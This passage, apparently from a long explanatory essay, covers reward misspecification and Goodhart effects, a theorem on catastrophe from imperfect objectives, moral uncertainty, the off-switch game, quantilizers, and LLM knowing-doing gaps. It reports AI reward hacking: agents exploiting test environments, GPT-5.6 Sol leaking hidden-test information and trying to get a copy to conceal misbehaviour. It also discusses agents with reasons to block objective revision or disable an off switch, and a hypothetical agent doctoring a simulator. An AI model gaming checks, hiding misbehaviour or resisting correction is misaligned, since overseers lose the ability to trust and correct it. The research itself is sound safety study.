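where d measures how far the selection has moved from the original responses, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for illustration, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to taking the best of about 150 responses. Taking the best of 22,000 brings d to about 3 and the true score down by a quarter.

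The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain a decline. If options really differ and the errors follow a bell curve, searching through more of them increases the disappointment but still finds better options. It matters how often very large errors occur. Errors are *heavy-tailed* when huge ones are rare but much more common than a bell curve allows. A simple case with a similar effect is a score that is exactly right 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise a random number between 100 and 1,000. If true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option is really worth, on average:

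| Options searched | Every score has a bell-curve error of 1 | One score in 1,000 is absurdly high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With up to 100 options, the score with rare absurd errors is the better guide because it is nearly always exact. Among 10,000 options, at least one will almost certainly have an absurd score, and the highest-scoring option is then no better than one picked at random. If the absurd scores fall mainly on harmful options, searching further gives a worse result than not searching at all.

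El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved in 2024 that whether optimising a measure becomes counterproductive depends critically on how heavy the tail of its error is. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed the same year that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward despite the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, yet are no more useful than that model. However, the errors in the actual reward models they examined were consistent with light tails.

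Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They consider it plausible that, by default, strong enough optimisation will make a system's behaviour worse without limit. They also argue that developers cannot locate in advance the point at which this decline will begin, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. The second claim is easier to accept than the first. Kwa and colleagues' measurements don't suggest that reward models already have the most dangerous kind of error, but a developer who has only seen a score rise can't infer from it when the true value will start to fall.

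A developer with a second, independent measure can at least notice when maximising the first starts to do harm. *ViCo* (2026) describes a system that learns to write code reproducing charts. Its developers doubled the usual length of training to 2,000 steps and regularly had another language model judge how closely the charts matched. The reward and the judge's scores rose together, and after step 1,500 the judge's score slipped only from 3.6 to 3.5. This is good evidence that harm doesn't always follow quickly. But the judge is also an imperfect measure, and 2,000 steps may be too few for the harm to appear.

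*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to identify more exactly when reward hacking begins. The researchers build a known bias into the grader, so they can score every output with and without it. They place the onset where the gap between the two scores grows and the shortcut that the bias rewards spreads among the high-scoring outputs. They reproduced six kinds of shortcut in this way. Outside such an experiment, a developer who had the unbiased score would train on it instead of the biased one.

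### A theorem about catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens when an extremely capable system maximises an imperfect score. In the paper's model, a designer gives an agent a *consequentialist* objective, a fixed score for outcomes that ignores how the agent brings them about. The agent then learns how its environment works and adopts the policy with the highest expected score. A consequentialist objective lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, for example by how closely they resemble what a person did.

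The designer's true values for outcomes lie between −1 and 1, and the score only approximates them. To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines:

- **Contemporary value** is the most the designer can expect from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or her values. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, so this is roughly the value of leaving things as they are.
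- **Primordial value** is the most she can expect from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a score unrelated to her values. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary score might rearrange the world in ways that leave little of what she cares about.

They assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two. Such a catastrophe need not involve any deaths, because with the threshold at its highest, any outcome worse than leaving things as they are would count. The word "catastrophic" fits only if, as they assume, most of what a powerful agent could turn the world into is nearly worthless to the designer.

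Their main theorem gives the least information about her values that the designer must put into the score to stay above the threshold. They measure it in bits, where one bit is at most what she conveys by answering one yes-or-no question. In its simplest version, outcomes are either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0, and the theorem is

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × [t log₂(t/s) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − s))]

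Here t is the threshold, s is the share of outcomes that are safe, and a is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. Suppose the designer wants a safe outcome at least half the time, so t is 0.5, and one outcome in 1,000 is safe. The expression in square brackets is then about 4 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, she needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

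The factor of a million arises because the designer must write the score before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. If we sort all outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable, the agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so she needs a safe outcome to score highest in about half of them, and the information she needs for each group adds up.

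Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far more than half a megabyte, and prohibitive. They give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An outcome here is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. If so, a plan covering millions or billions of possible outcomes would take millions or billions of terabytes.

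This step is weaker than the theorem. The expression in square brackets depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one would be. If one future in 1,000 is safe, the designer needs only about 10 bits to single out a safe one, even if a complete description would fill a terabyte. The designer would need a terabyte only if safe futures were almost unimaginably rare.

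### Why competence is the danger

In this model, an incompetent agent is nearly harmless. A coding agent that typed at random would struggle to get any change to the grid's software accepted. A capable agent scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests could do much more harm. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading passes a safety limit, so the agent relaxes the limits. It then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. These changes give it an excellent score but put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

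Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can rule out any particular failure they have identified, but they think there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. A more capable agent can bring about more outcomes, so it is more likely to find one whose score is far too high.

Limiting the agent's capability reduces this risk, and the right limit can make the agent useful. Marklund and colleagues start from policies chosen without any information and let the agent move away from them only gradually. The agent's probability of following a policy is the original probability multiplied by e^(λ × score), where λ (lambda) is the optimisation pressure, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The drift penalty in language-model training has the same form, with a large penalty corresponding to a small λ.

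Suppose an agent initially does one of two ordinary things, half the time each. They are worth 0.4 and 0.6 to the designer, and the score gives them 0 and 1. There is also a one-in-a-million chance of an exploit that is worth −1 but scores 20:

| Pressure λ | Chance of the exploit | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.03% | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.94 | 0.50 |
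| 1 | 99.6% | 19.93 | −0.99 |

A little optimisation pressure improves the outcome because the score ranks the two ordinary policies correctly. Slightly more pressure cancels the gain, and twice as much again is disastrous, even though the score rises throughout.

Marklund and colleagues call their general result Goldilocks' law. Some score and some level of optimisation pressure do better than the contemporary value, however few bits the designer conveys, as long as the uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a score that combines a little information about the designer's values with a lot of random noise. A small enough amount of pressure on this score improves the result on average. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the right pressure, and the improvement may be tiny. A designer who wants a cure for cancer may need far more capability than the safe level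 allows.

### If the designer can revise the objective

The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. In reality, someone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that most blackouts are. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories and all outcomes in a category have the same value. They argue that knowing the categories hardly reduces the information needed, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

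That argument fails for broad categories. The factor 1/a in the bound depends on the *most* attainable category. "The grid runs much as it does now" covers a vast number of possible futures, and a capable agent could almost always bring about one of them. If that counts as one category, a is close to 1 and the example needs only about 4 bits. The designer would still have to define the category to exclude a grid with relaxed safety limits and a doctored simulator, which is a serious problem but a different one from listing billions of outcomes.

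The most important assumption is that the designer fixes the objective in advance and never revises it. Real developers correct rewards when they see bad behaviour. In the simple example, an agent that already knew which outcomes were attainable could propose them one at a time for the designer to accept or reject. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the designer would find a safe one after 1,000 proposals on average, giving one bit of feedback on each, whereas covering every contingency beforehand would take at least 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that continual updating should do better than a fixed objective, but leave open when it would avert catastrophe.

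Revising the score works only if the designer recognises a bad outcome before it does irreversible harm. The grid's operators might see falling outages and passed tests and approve both. The agent must also allow the revision. An agent that maximises its current score has a reason to prevent a revision that would lower that score, much as Thornley's theorem shows that many agents have a reason to interfere with an off switch. The catastrophe theorem is therefore best read as a strong argument against deploying a very capable maximiser with a score that nobody can change. It doesn't show that developers who monitor and correct their systems will fail.

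Many current systems differ from the model in another way, because developers typically train them, stop early and then deploy them without further learning. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything in use, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. Maier and colleagues add that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, because the system has limited capacity and sees limited data, and training stops before reaching the optimum. They treat the resulting errors as further sources of danger. But stopping before the optimum is also one way Marklund and colleagues would limit an agent's capability.

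### Models that exploit their scores

A system is *reward hacking* when it raises its score by exploiting flaws in the measure instead of achieving the outcome it was meant to measure. Current language models do this most visibly in programming, where an automatic test decides whether they have succeeded. *SCARCE* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. An agent reasoned that the hidden test probably came from the project's published fix, and considered whether the files already contained that fix, instead of working out its own.

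Thinking about the grader doesn't always lead to cheating. In a separate negotiation exercise in *SCARCE*, agents running the model GLM-5.3 had no time left before their deadline but still had to make a bid. One agent suspected it was being tested on whether it would invent a workable bid, and concluded that it should state the constraint honestly. But an agent that answers honestly because a grader might be checking could answer differently if it thought nobody was.

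*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests for this dependence directly. Two versions of a model from OpenAI's o3 line shifted their behaviour towards a grader's preferences, while GPT-5.5 shifted slightly away from them in one condition. The researchers expect further reinforcement learning to make models more reward-seeking, since following the grader is a reliable way to earn reward. They also found that no single visible sign, such as what a model wrote about rewards, reliably indicated how reward-seeking it was.

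A comparison of two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that reinforcement learning contributes to reward hacking. In a test with software tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases, and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that reports these figures, calls the evidence suggestive and does not conclude from comparisons between models that larger ones exploit flaws more often.

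Such exploitation can make a system's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a post on the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

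The result depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. But GPT-5.6 might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, so this estimate may be too low. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

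METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the general trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It also cautions that a task's wording can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating doesn't depend on the model alone.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so overt, since this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. It would not necessarily be reassured by less detected cheating in the next model, which might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, because penalising bad intentions there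 might only teach it to stop writing them down.

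## Choosing while the weights are uncertain

An agent that suspects its score is wrong can keep several sets of weights, with a probability attached to each, instead of maximising that score. Unlike the woman choosing between law and the clarinet, it thinks one set is right but doesn't know which. It can average over the sets, ask someone who knows more, or choose cautiously.

### Averaging over the weights

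The drinker may be unsure whether tomorrow's pain deserves full weight, which makes the evening worth −4, or half weight, which makes it worth +1. If she thinks both weights are equally likely, the evening is worth −1.5 on average, so she stays at home. She should go out only if she is more than 80 per cent confident that half weight is right.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the same rule for someone unsure which moral theory is true. The calculation works as it does for expected utility, but her *credence* in each theory, meaning her degree of belief from 0 to 1, replaces the probability of each outcome.

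MacAskill and his co-authors' main argument is that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. In their example, Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat chicken if chickens are persons, but she isn't certain whether they are. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If factual and moral doubts called for different rules, she might need to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which they find bizarre.

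Averaging stops a person from ignoring a view that is probably wrong but would make her choice terrible if it were right. However, such a view can then determine her choice even though it is probably wrong. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that failing to give money to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that saving a child's life costs about 3,200 dollars. By their rough estimate, at least ten times as much is at stake if Singer is right as if he is wrong, so someone with a credence of 0.1 in his view should give the money. They think she may keep it if her credence is below 0.01.

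They deny that this makes averaging too demanding. If Singer's conclusion seems too demanding, that is a reason to have lower credence in it, and using the same reason against averaging would count it twice. But however low her credence in a theory, it can still determine her choice if the stakes it assigns are high enough. A credence of one in a million is enough if those stakes are more than a million times as high as the stakes under every other theory.

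### Whether two theories share a unit

The drinker's average depends on how she scales each set of weights, which seemed not to matter when she had only one set. So far, both sets have given tonight's pleasure a weight of 1. If she instead makes each set add up to one, as analysts usually do, the evening scores −2 at full weight and about +0.67 at half weight. She should then go out if she is more than 75 per cent confident in the half weight. At 78 per cent confidence, she should go out under this scaling but stay in under the original one.

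Moral theories have the same problem, often without even a shared unit to start from. Suppose option A scores 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option B scores the reverse, and the agent's credences are 0.6 and 0.4:

- On the original scales: A gets 0.6 × 10 = 6 and B gets 0.4 × 10 = 4
- With the second theory's scale doubled: A still gets 6 and B gets 0.4 × 20 = 8

As with Harsanyi's sum, doubling one scale reverses the decision.

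We might try to set the exchange rate between two theories' units using a judgment the theories share. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's well-being, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Both imply that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one. MacAskill and colleagues test this with a drug that would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, taking the prioritarian value of a life to be the square root of its length. Saving one of them adds 9 utilitarian units whether both women are 16 or both are 64. It adds √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit if they are 16, but only √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 if they are 64. One prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

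Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same highest and lowest scores. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this favours theories that class most actions as either acceptable or terrible. They imagine someone with 99 per cent credence in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Under Lockhart's proposal, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. She therefore mustn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, although she is almost certain that she should.

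They prefer to equalise the *variance*, which measures how widely a theory's scores spread around their average. To do this, the agent subtracts the theory's average score from each of its scores and divides by the standard deviation. The table shows the effect on one of their examples, with a credence of 0.5 in each theory:

| Option | First theory | Second theory | Average as given | Average with equal variance |
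|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | −0.30 |

With the scores as given, the second theory's larger numbers determine the choice, and C narrowly wins. If the agent rescales the scores so that both theories have equal variance, it chooses B, which scores nearly as high as the top option under each theory.

This method's verdict can depend on which options the agent includes when measuring the spread. In the earlier choice between (10, 0) and (0, 10), equalising the variance makes A win by 0.2 to −0.2, whatever scales the theories use. Suppose the agent adds a third option that scores −10 on the first theory and 0 on the second. Nobody would choose it, but it widens the first theory's spread, so a 10-point advantage on that theory counts for less, and B wins by 0.57 to 0.45. The agent can avoid such reversals by measuring the spread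 over all possible options, not just those available now. But then, as MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to specify how much each possible option counts.

### Following the likeliest theory

An agent that follows the theory it thinks most likely needs no common unit, but its decisions depend on whether it counts similar theories as one or several. Suppose Sophie has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which requires her to kill one person to save ten, and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, and gives each of them 30 per cent. Both versions still require her to kill, but the most likely theory is now the one that forbids it.

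Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman suggest treating two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues object that this would divide theories too finely. Someone with 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism would have to follow utilitarianism, even where all 98 versions opposed it.

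She could instead choose the option that is most likely to be permissible. This avoids the problem of counting but ignores how wrong the options might be. Another of their characters, Susan, thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is as likely to matter as not. One way of using her medicine is permissible if the chimpanzee's welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and a second way is the reverse. A third is slightly wrong in either case, so both rules exclude it, although it is the only one that doesn't risk a grave wrong.

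### Bargaining between theories

Another approach is to imagine that each theory has a representative and that the representatives negotiate. A standard solution, due to the mathematician John Nash, looks at what each party gains compared with having no agreement. It raises each gain to a power, here the credence in that party's theory, and picks the agreement with the largest product. If the agent takes A with probability p and B otherwise, the product is

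(10p)^0.6 × (10(1 − p))^0.4

This is largest when p is 0.6. Doubling the second theory's scale multiplies every possible product by the same number, so p doesn't change.

The main objection is that the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the first theory's representative would get 4 without an agreement, instead of 0, p rises to 0.76. An employer and a union know roughly what they would lose in a strike, but nothing comparable determines what the representatives of two theories in one person's head would get without an agreement.

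*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) has the theories vote instead. One system, *Nash voting*, sometimes fails to account for the stakes or misses a good compromise, because the votes are tactical and don't match each theory's preferences. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, letting each theory set only the zero and unit of its own scores leads to a form of equal variance. It also extends the method to agents that make a sequence of choices, where the variance has to be averaged over the steps.

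### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, note that if an agent can learn nothing more about its reward, it will behave exactly the same when it replaces all the possible rewards with their average. But if someone it can ask knows more, asking may be better.

In their game, a robot has a plan and wants to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know how much the plan is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it continue or presses the off switch. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

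- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait for a perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A perfect judge stops the plan only when it is bad, so the robot keeps the gains and avoids the losses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The proof assumes that the judge's decision is evidence about the plan. If the switch went off at random, waiting would not beat the better of the other two choices.

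People make mistakes. If the judge errs with probability q, the robot loses 6q from good plans that she stops and 8q from bad plans that she approves, so waiting is worth 6 − 14q. Waiting is still better than switching off if she errs less than about 43 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less often when more is at stake. For example, if the judge wrongly stops the good plan 12 per cent of the time but approves the bad one only 2 per cent of the time, waiting is worth about 5.1.

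As the robot becomes more confident in its plan, it needs a better judge to make waiting worthwhile:

| Probability that the plan is good | Best value without waiting | Value of waiting | Wait if the judge errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 (switch off) | 6 − 14q | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 (act) | 9 − 11q | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 (act) | 9.9 − 10.1q | 2% |
| 1 | 10 (act) | 10 − 10q | Never |

This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

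### When the robot has no more to learn

The bottom row of the table is also the basis of the main objection, which critics call the problem of *fully updated deference*. With each answer, the robot learns something about what people want. Once it has learned all it can, it gains no new information from another press of the switch, so it has no further reason to wait.

A robot may learn the wrong thing about what people want because it started from a bad *prior*, the probabilities it had before seeing any evidence. It would then still need an off switch, even if, as a defender can reply, a robot that knows what people want does not. Suppose the robot gives the plan a 99 per cent chance of being good when the right figure is 60 per cent, and the judge errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so it acts. With the right figure, acting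 is worth −2 and waiting 5.3. If the robot's prior gives no probability to the plan being bad, it will treat every press of the switch as a mistake, so the switch fails when people most need it.

A robot that has no idea what people want can't choose a plan worth proposing, so designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also warn that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. If it had other sources, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

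*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a step in which the person first tells the robot something about her preferences. It similarly finds that if her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone is not enough. Both papers analyse one decision mathematically, so they show what an ideal robot would have reason to do, not what training produces.

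### Treating the reward as evidence

A robot can also learn from the reward it already has, using *inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017. They reasoned that an engineer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what she wants only in situations like those. The robot considers many goals she might have and gives more probability to those that her reward would have served well in the setting she designed it for.

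Suppose a designer wrote the delivery robot's reward for a dry building, and the robot later reaches a flooded corridor. Her reward has no term for water, but it would have worked equally well in the dry building whether or not she minded the robot driving through water. The robot should therefore treat her preference as uncertain. If driving through the water is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and a detour is worth −1, a robot that maximizes the average still drives through, because the water averages 0. It takes the detour only if it also has a cautious rule, such as avoiding the option with the worst possible result.

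The researchers tried this in small simulated grids with a kind of terrain missing from the training maps. The method helps in situations the engineer never considered. It doesn't help if her building had puddles and she forgot to penalise them, because the robot would treat the omission as evidence that she doesn't mind water.

*Assistance games* extend the off-switch game to longer tasks. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the assistant has to work it out from what she does. In practice, there can be too many possible goals to consider one at a time. *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses this problem in an environment similar to the building game Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

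In an assistance game, the designers specify the probability distribution that the goal is drawn from, so they can give the assistant the right prior. They can't be sure of having the right prior for real people's goals. An assistant that does well in the game can find one goal among an enormous number of possibilities, but it might still be hard to correct if a person wanted something outside those possibilities.

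### Preparing for the worst case

A cautious agent can judge each option by its lowest score on any set of weights it considers possible. As with the careful AI assistant, a compromise at (4, 4) then beats (10, 0) and (0, 10). The agent needs no credences, and it won't choose an option that is disastrous on one set of weights just because it scores well on another. But it needs a common scale, because it compares one theory's lowest scores with another's.

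Because the worst-case rule ignores how likely each theory is to be right, it can also give up a large benefit for a tiny one. It ranks an option that scores 1 under both theories above one that scores 1,000 under the first and 0 under the second, even if the second theory has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Singha notes that systems trained for the worst case often become too conservative. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a milder version of the rule, ranking chatbot responses by the low end of their possible scores. This reduced how often the model ranked harmful responses above the alternatives.

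The agent also needs some limit on which weights are possible. If it must allow for every conceivable reward, every option is terrible under some of them, and the rule gives it no basis for choosing. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses human demonstrations to set the limit. He treats the true reward as the written reward plus a hidden part that the designer left out, and assumes that people demonstrating the task do reasonably well on the hidden part. This limits how badly an agent can do on that part if it stays close to their behavior.

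### Choosing at random among good options

This is the idea behind *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from, say, the top 10 per cent instead of taking the best (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

Suppose a person might take any of 1,000 actions with equal probability. Of these, 999 are worth between 0 and 10, spread evenly, and the score rates them correctly. The other is an exploit that is worth −100 but gets the highest score:

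| How the agent chooses | Chance of the exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| At random from the top 50% | 0.2% | 7.3 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 8.4 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | −1.0 |
| The highest-scoring action | 100% | −100 |

Choosing from the top 10 per cent makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was under the original distribution. Taylor proved that the expected harm is therefore also at most ten times that of the original distribution, however badly the score overrates some actions. For the top 1 per cent, the limit is a hundred times. But the agent gives up some of its best ideas and never does anything that the original distribution excludes.

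*Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that nobody knows where a trustworthy distribution would come from or how to set the cut-off. In the example, a designer who narrows the selection from 50 to 10 per cent sees better results and may keep narrowing it until a sudden failure somewhere between 10 and 1 per cent.

Taylor showed that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, because small risks add up. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of taking the exploit in each choice has a 63 per cent chance of taking it at least once in a hundred choices. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep its rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if that would be bizarre under the original distribution. But programmers write maximising software every day, so handing decisions to a maximiser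 may not be bizarre under a distribution based on what people do.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a similar agent explores every state and then stays in one chosen at random from those with a high enough observed reward. Its average regret is close to zero when only a small fraction of the states have a false observed reward. Choosing at random helps because a maximiser would seek out the states with false rewards. Random choice would make no difference if the false rewards were scattered at random.

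Carey compared quantilizers with maximisers and with plain imitation of people in three simulated tasks:

- **Mountain Car:** a car has to reach a finish line, but its written reward is for being as far to the right as possible, so the maximiser stays on the right-hand hill.
- **Hopper:** a one-legged robot has to move forward, but its written reward is for leaning forward, so the maximiser falls over.
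- **Video Pinball:** the written reward is the game's score, and the maximiser traps the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counts as cheating.

The quantilizers beat the maximisers on true performance in all three tasks, but they beat imitation only in Hopper, where a quantilizer that used the top 1 per cent of demonstrations clearly won. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's theory would have predicted the best result in Video Pinball, the only task that met the condition for its guarantee. Under that condition, the written reward can overrate an action by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. The theory also assumes an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey had to train approximate ones from a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations.

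Carey's method works only for tasks that people can demonstrate. In a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, an advocate of risk-averse AI systems says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The risk-averse systems proposed there would still maximise expected utility, but each further gain of the same size would add less utility, as with a square root function.

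### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha's method, which lowers scores where value estimates or annotators disagree, still takes the highest-scoring option afterwards. With the settings in most of the experiments, an option's score becomes

estimated value / (1 + disagreement among estimates + disagreement among annotators)

An option with an estimated value of 4 and disagreements of 0.5 and 1 scores 4/(1 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.6. An option with an estimated value of 3 and two disagreements of 0.1 scores 3/(1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5, so the agent prefers it.

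The formula has a flaw when values are negative. An option with an estimated value of −10 and disagreements of 2 each scores −10/5 = −2, which is better than the −3 scored by a certain loss of 3. Uncertainty would therefore make the agent reckless. Singha's proofs that uncertainty lowers the score cover only positive values, but whether a value is positive depends on where the designer sets zero.

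Singha tested the method in simulated grids where an agent should reach a goal and avoid traps that give a misleading reward. In the largest grid, a standard learning agent visited the traps about 4,290 times over the last 100 runs, while the agent with discounting visited them 274 times. In a smaller grid, the standard agent made 16.2 visits per run, agents that estimated both kinds of disagreement but didn't discount for them made 13.5, and agents that also applied the discount made almost none.

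These results are weak evidence about real annotators, because Singha simulated the annotators and made one of them five times as erratic at the traps as elsewhere. Their disagreement therefore marked exactly the places the agent needed to avoid. The agent may also have achieved little beyond avoiding the traps. In the smaller grid, its true return settled at about −4.0. Each step reduced the return by 0.1 and a run lasted at most 40 steps, so an agent that wandered until time ran out, without reaching the goal, would get the same result.

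## Whether language models act on their own evaluations

Sam's friend can only compare what Sam says with what he does. To study Socrates' question in a language model, researchers can also present the same choice thousands of times, change one sentence of the prompt, read the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and examine its internal states, none of which is possible with Sam. In these experiments, "belief", "value" and "judgment" refer to what researchers measure in a model's outputs and internal states, and imply nothing about consciousness.

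### Working out the best option and choosing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's model Gemma2 27B a *bandit* task. The model faces a row of buttons, each of which pays a random reward around an average that the model doesn't know, and it has 50 presses to collect as much as it can. Pressing the best button so far earns a reward, while trying a new one might reveal something better. A standard rule balances the two by scoring each button as

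average reward so far + √(2 log t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is how many of them went to this button. The second term is large for buttons the player has rarely pressed and infinite for buttons she has never pressed.

The researchers asked the model to write out this rule, compute the scores and act on them. They counted its working as correct if it identified the top-scoring button, which it did in 87 per cent of decisions. Yet the model chose the top-scoring button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried, although another button scored higher. The paper is unclear about whether the 21 and 58 per cent are shares of all decisions or only of those with correct working. If they are shares of all decisions, the model acted correctly in 24 per cent of the cases where its working was correct; otherwise,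 it did so in 21 per cent.

The paper prints one of these failures in full. The model has tried only two buttons, and it scores blue at 1.17, green at 1.47 and every other button at infinity. It then writes that green has the highest score and presses it. Unlike Sam, who says that abstaining would be best and drinks anyway, the model acts on its final verdict, but that verdict contradicts its own scores. It is closer to Davidson's akratic, who draws a different conclusion from the one her reasons support. Finding out how many of the greedy presses came about this way would require counting how often the last verdict before the press names the right button.

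Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train smaller versions of the model on the rewards they earned. The trained models lost less reward, and the smallest tried more buttons. They conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but the evidence is indirect because they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained only the models with 2 and 9 billion. Making the model try every button once at the start helped most. The largest model then nearly matched the standard rule, so its main difficulty was evidently with options it had never tried.

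### Missing information and unused information

An agent can choose badly because it lacks information or because it doesn't act on the information it has. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, try to measure these two causes separately. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move around a 9-by-9 grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid at every step and chose one of four moves. The researchers recorded 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions.

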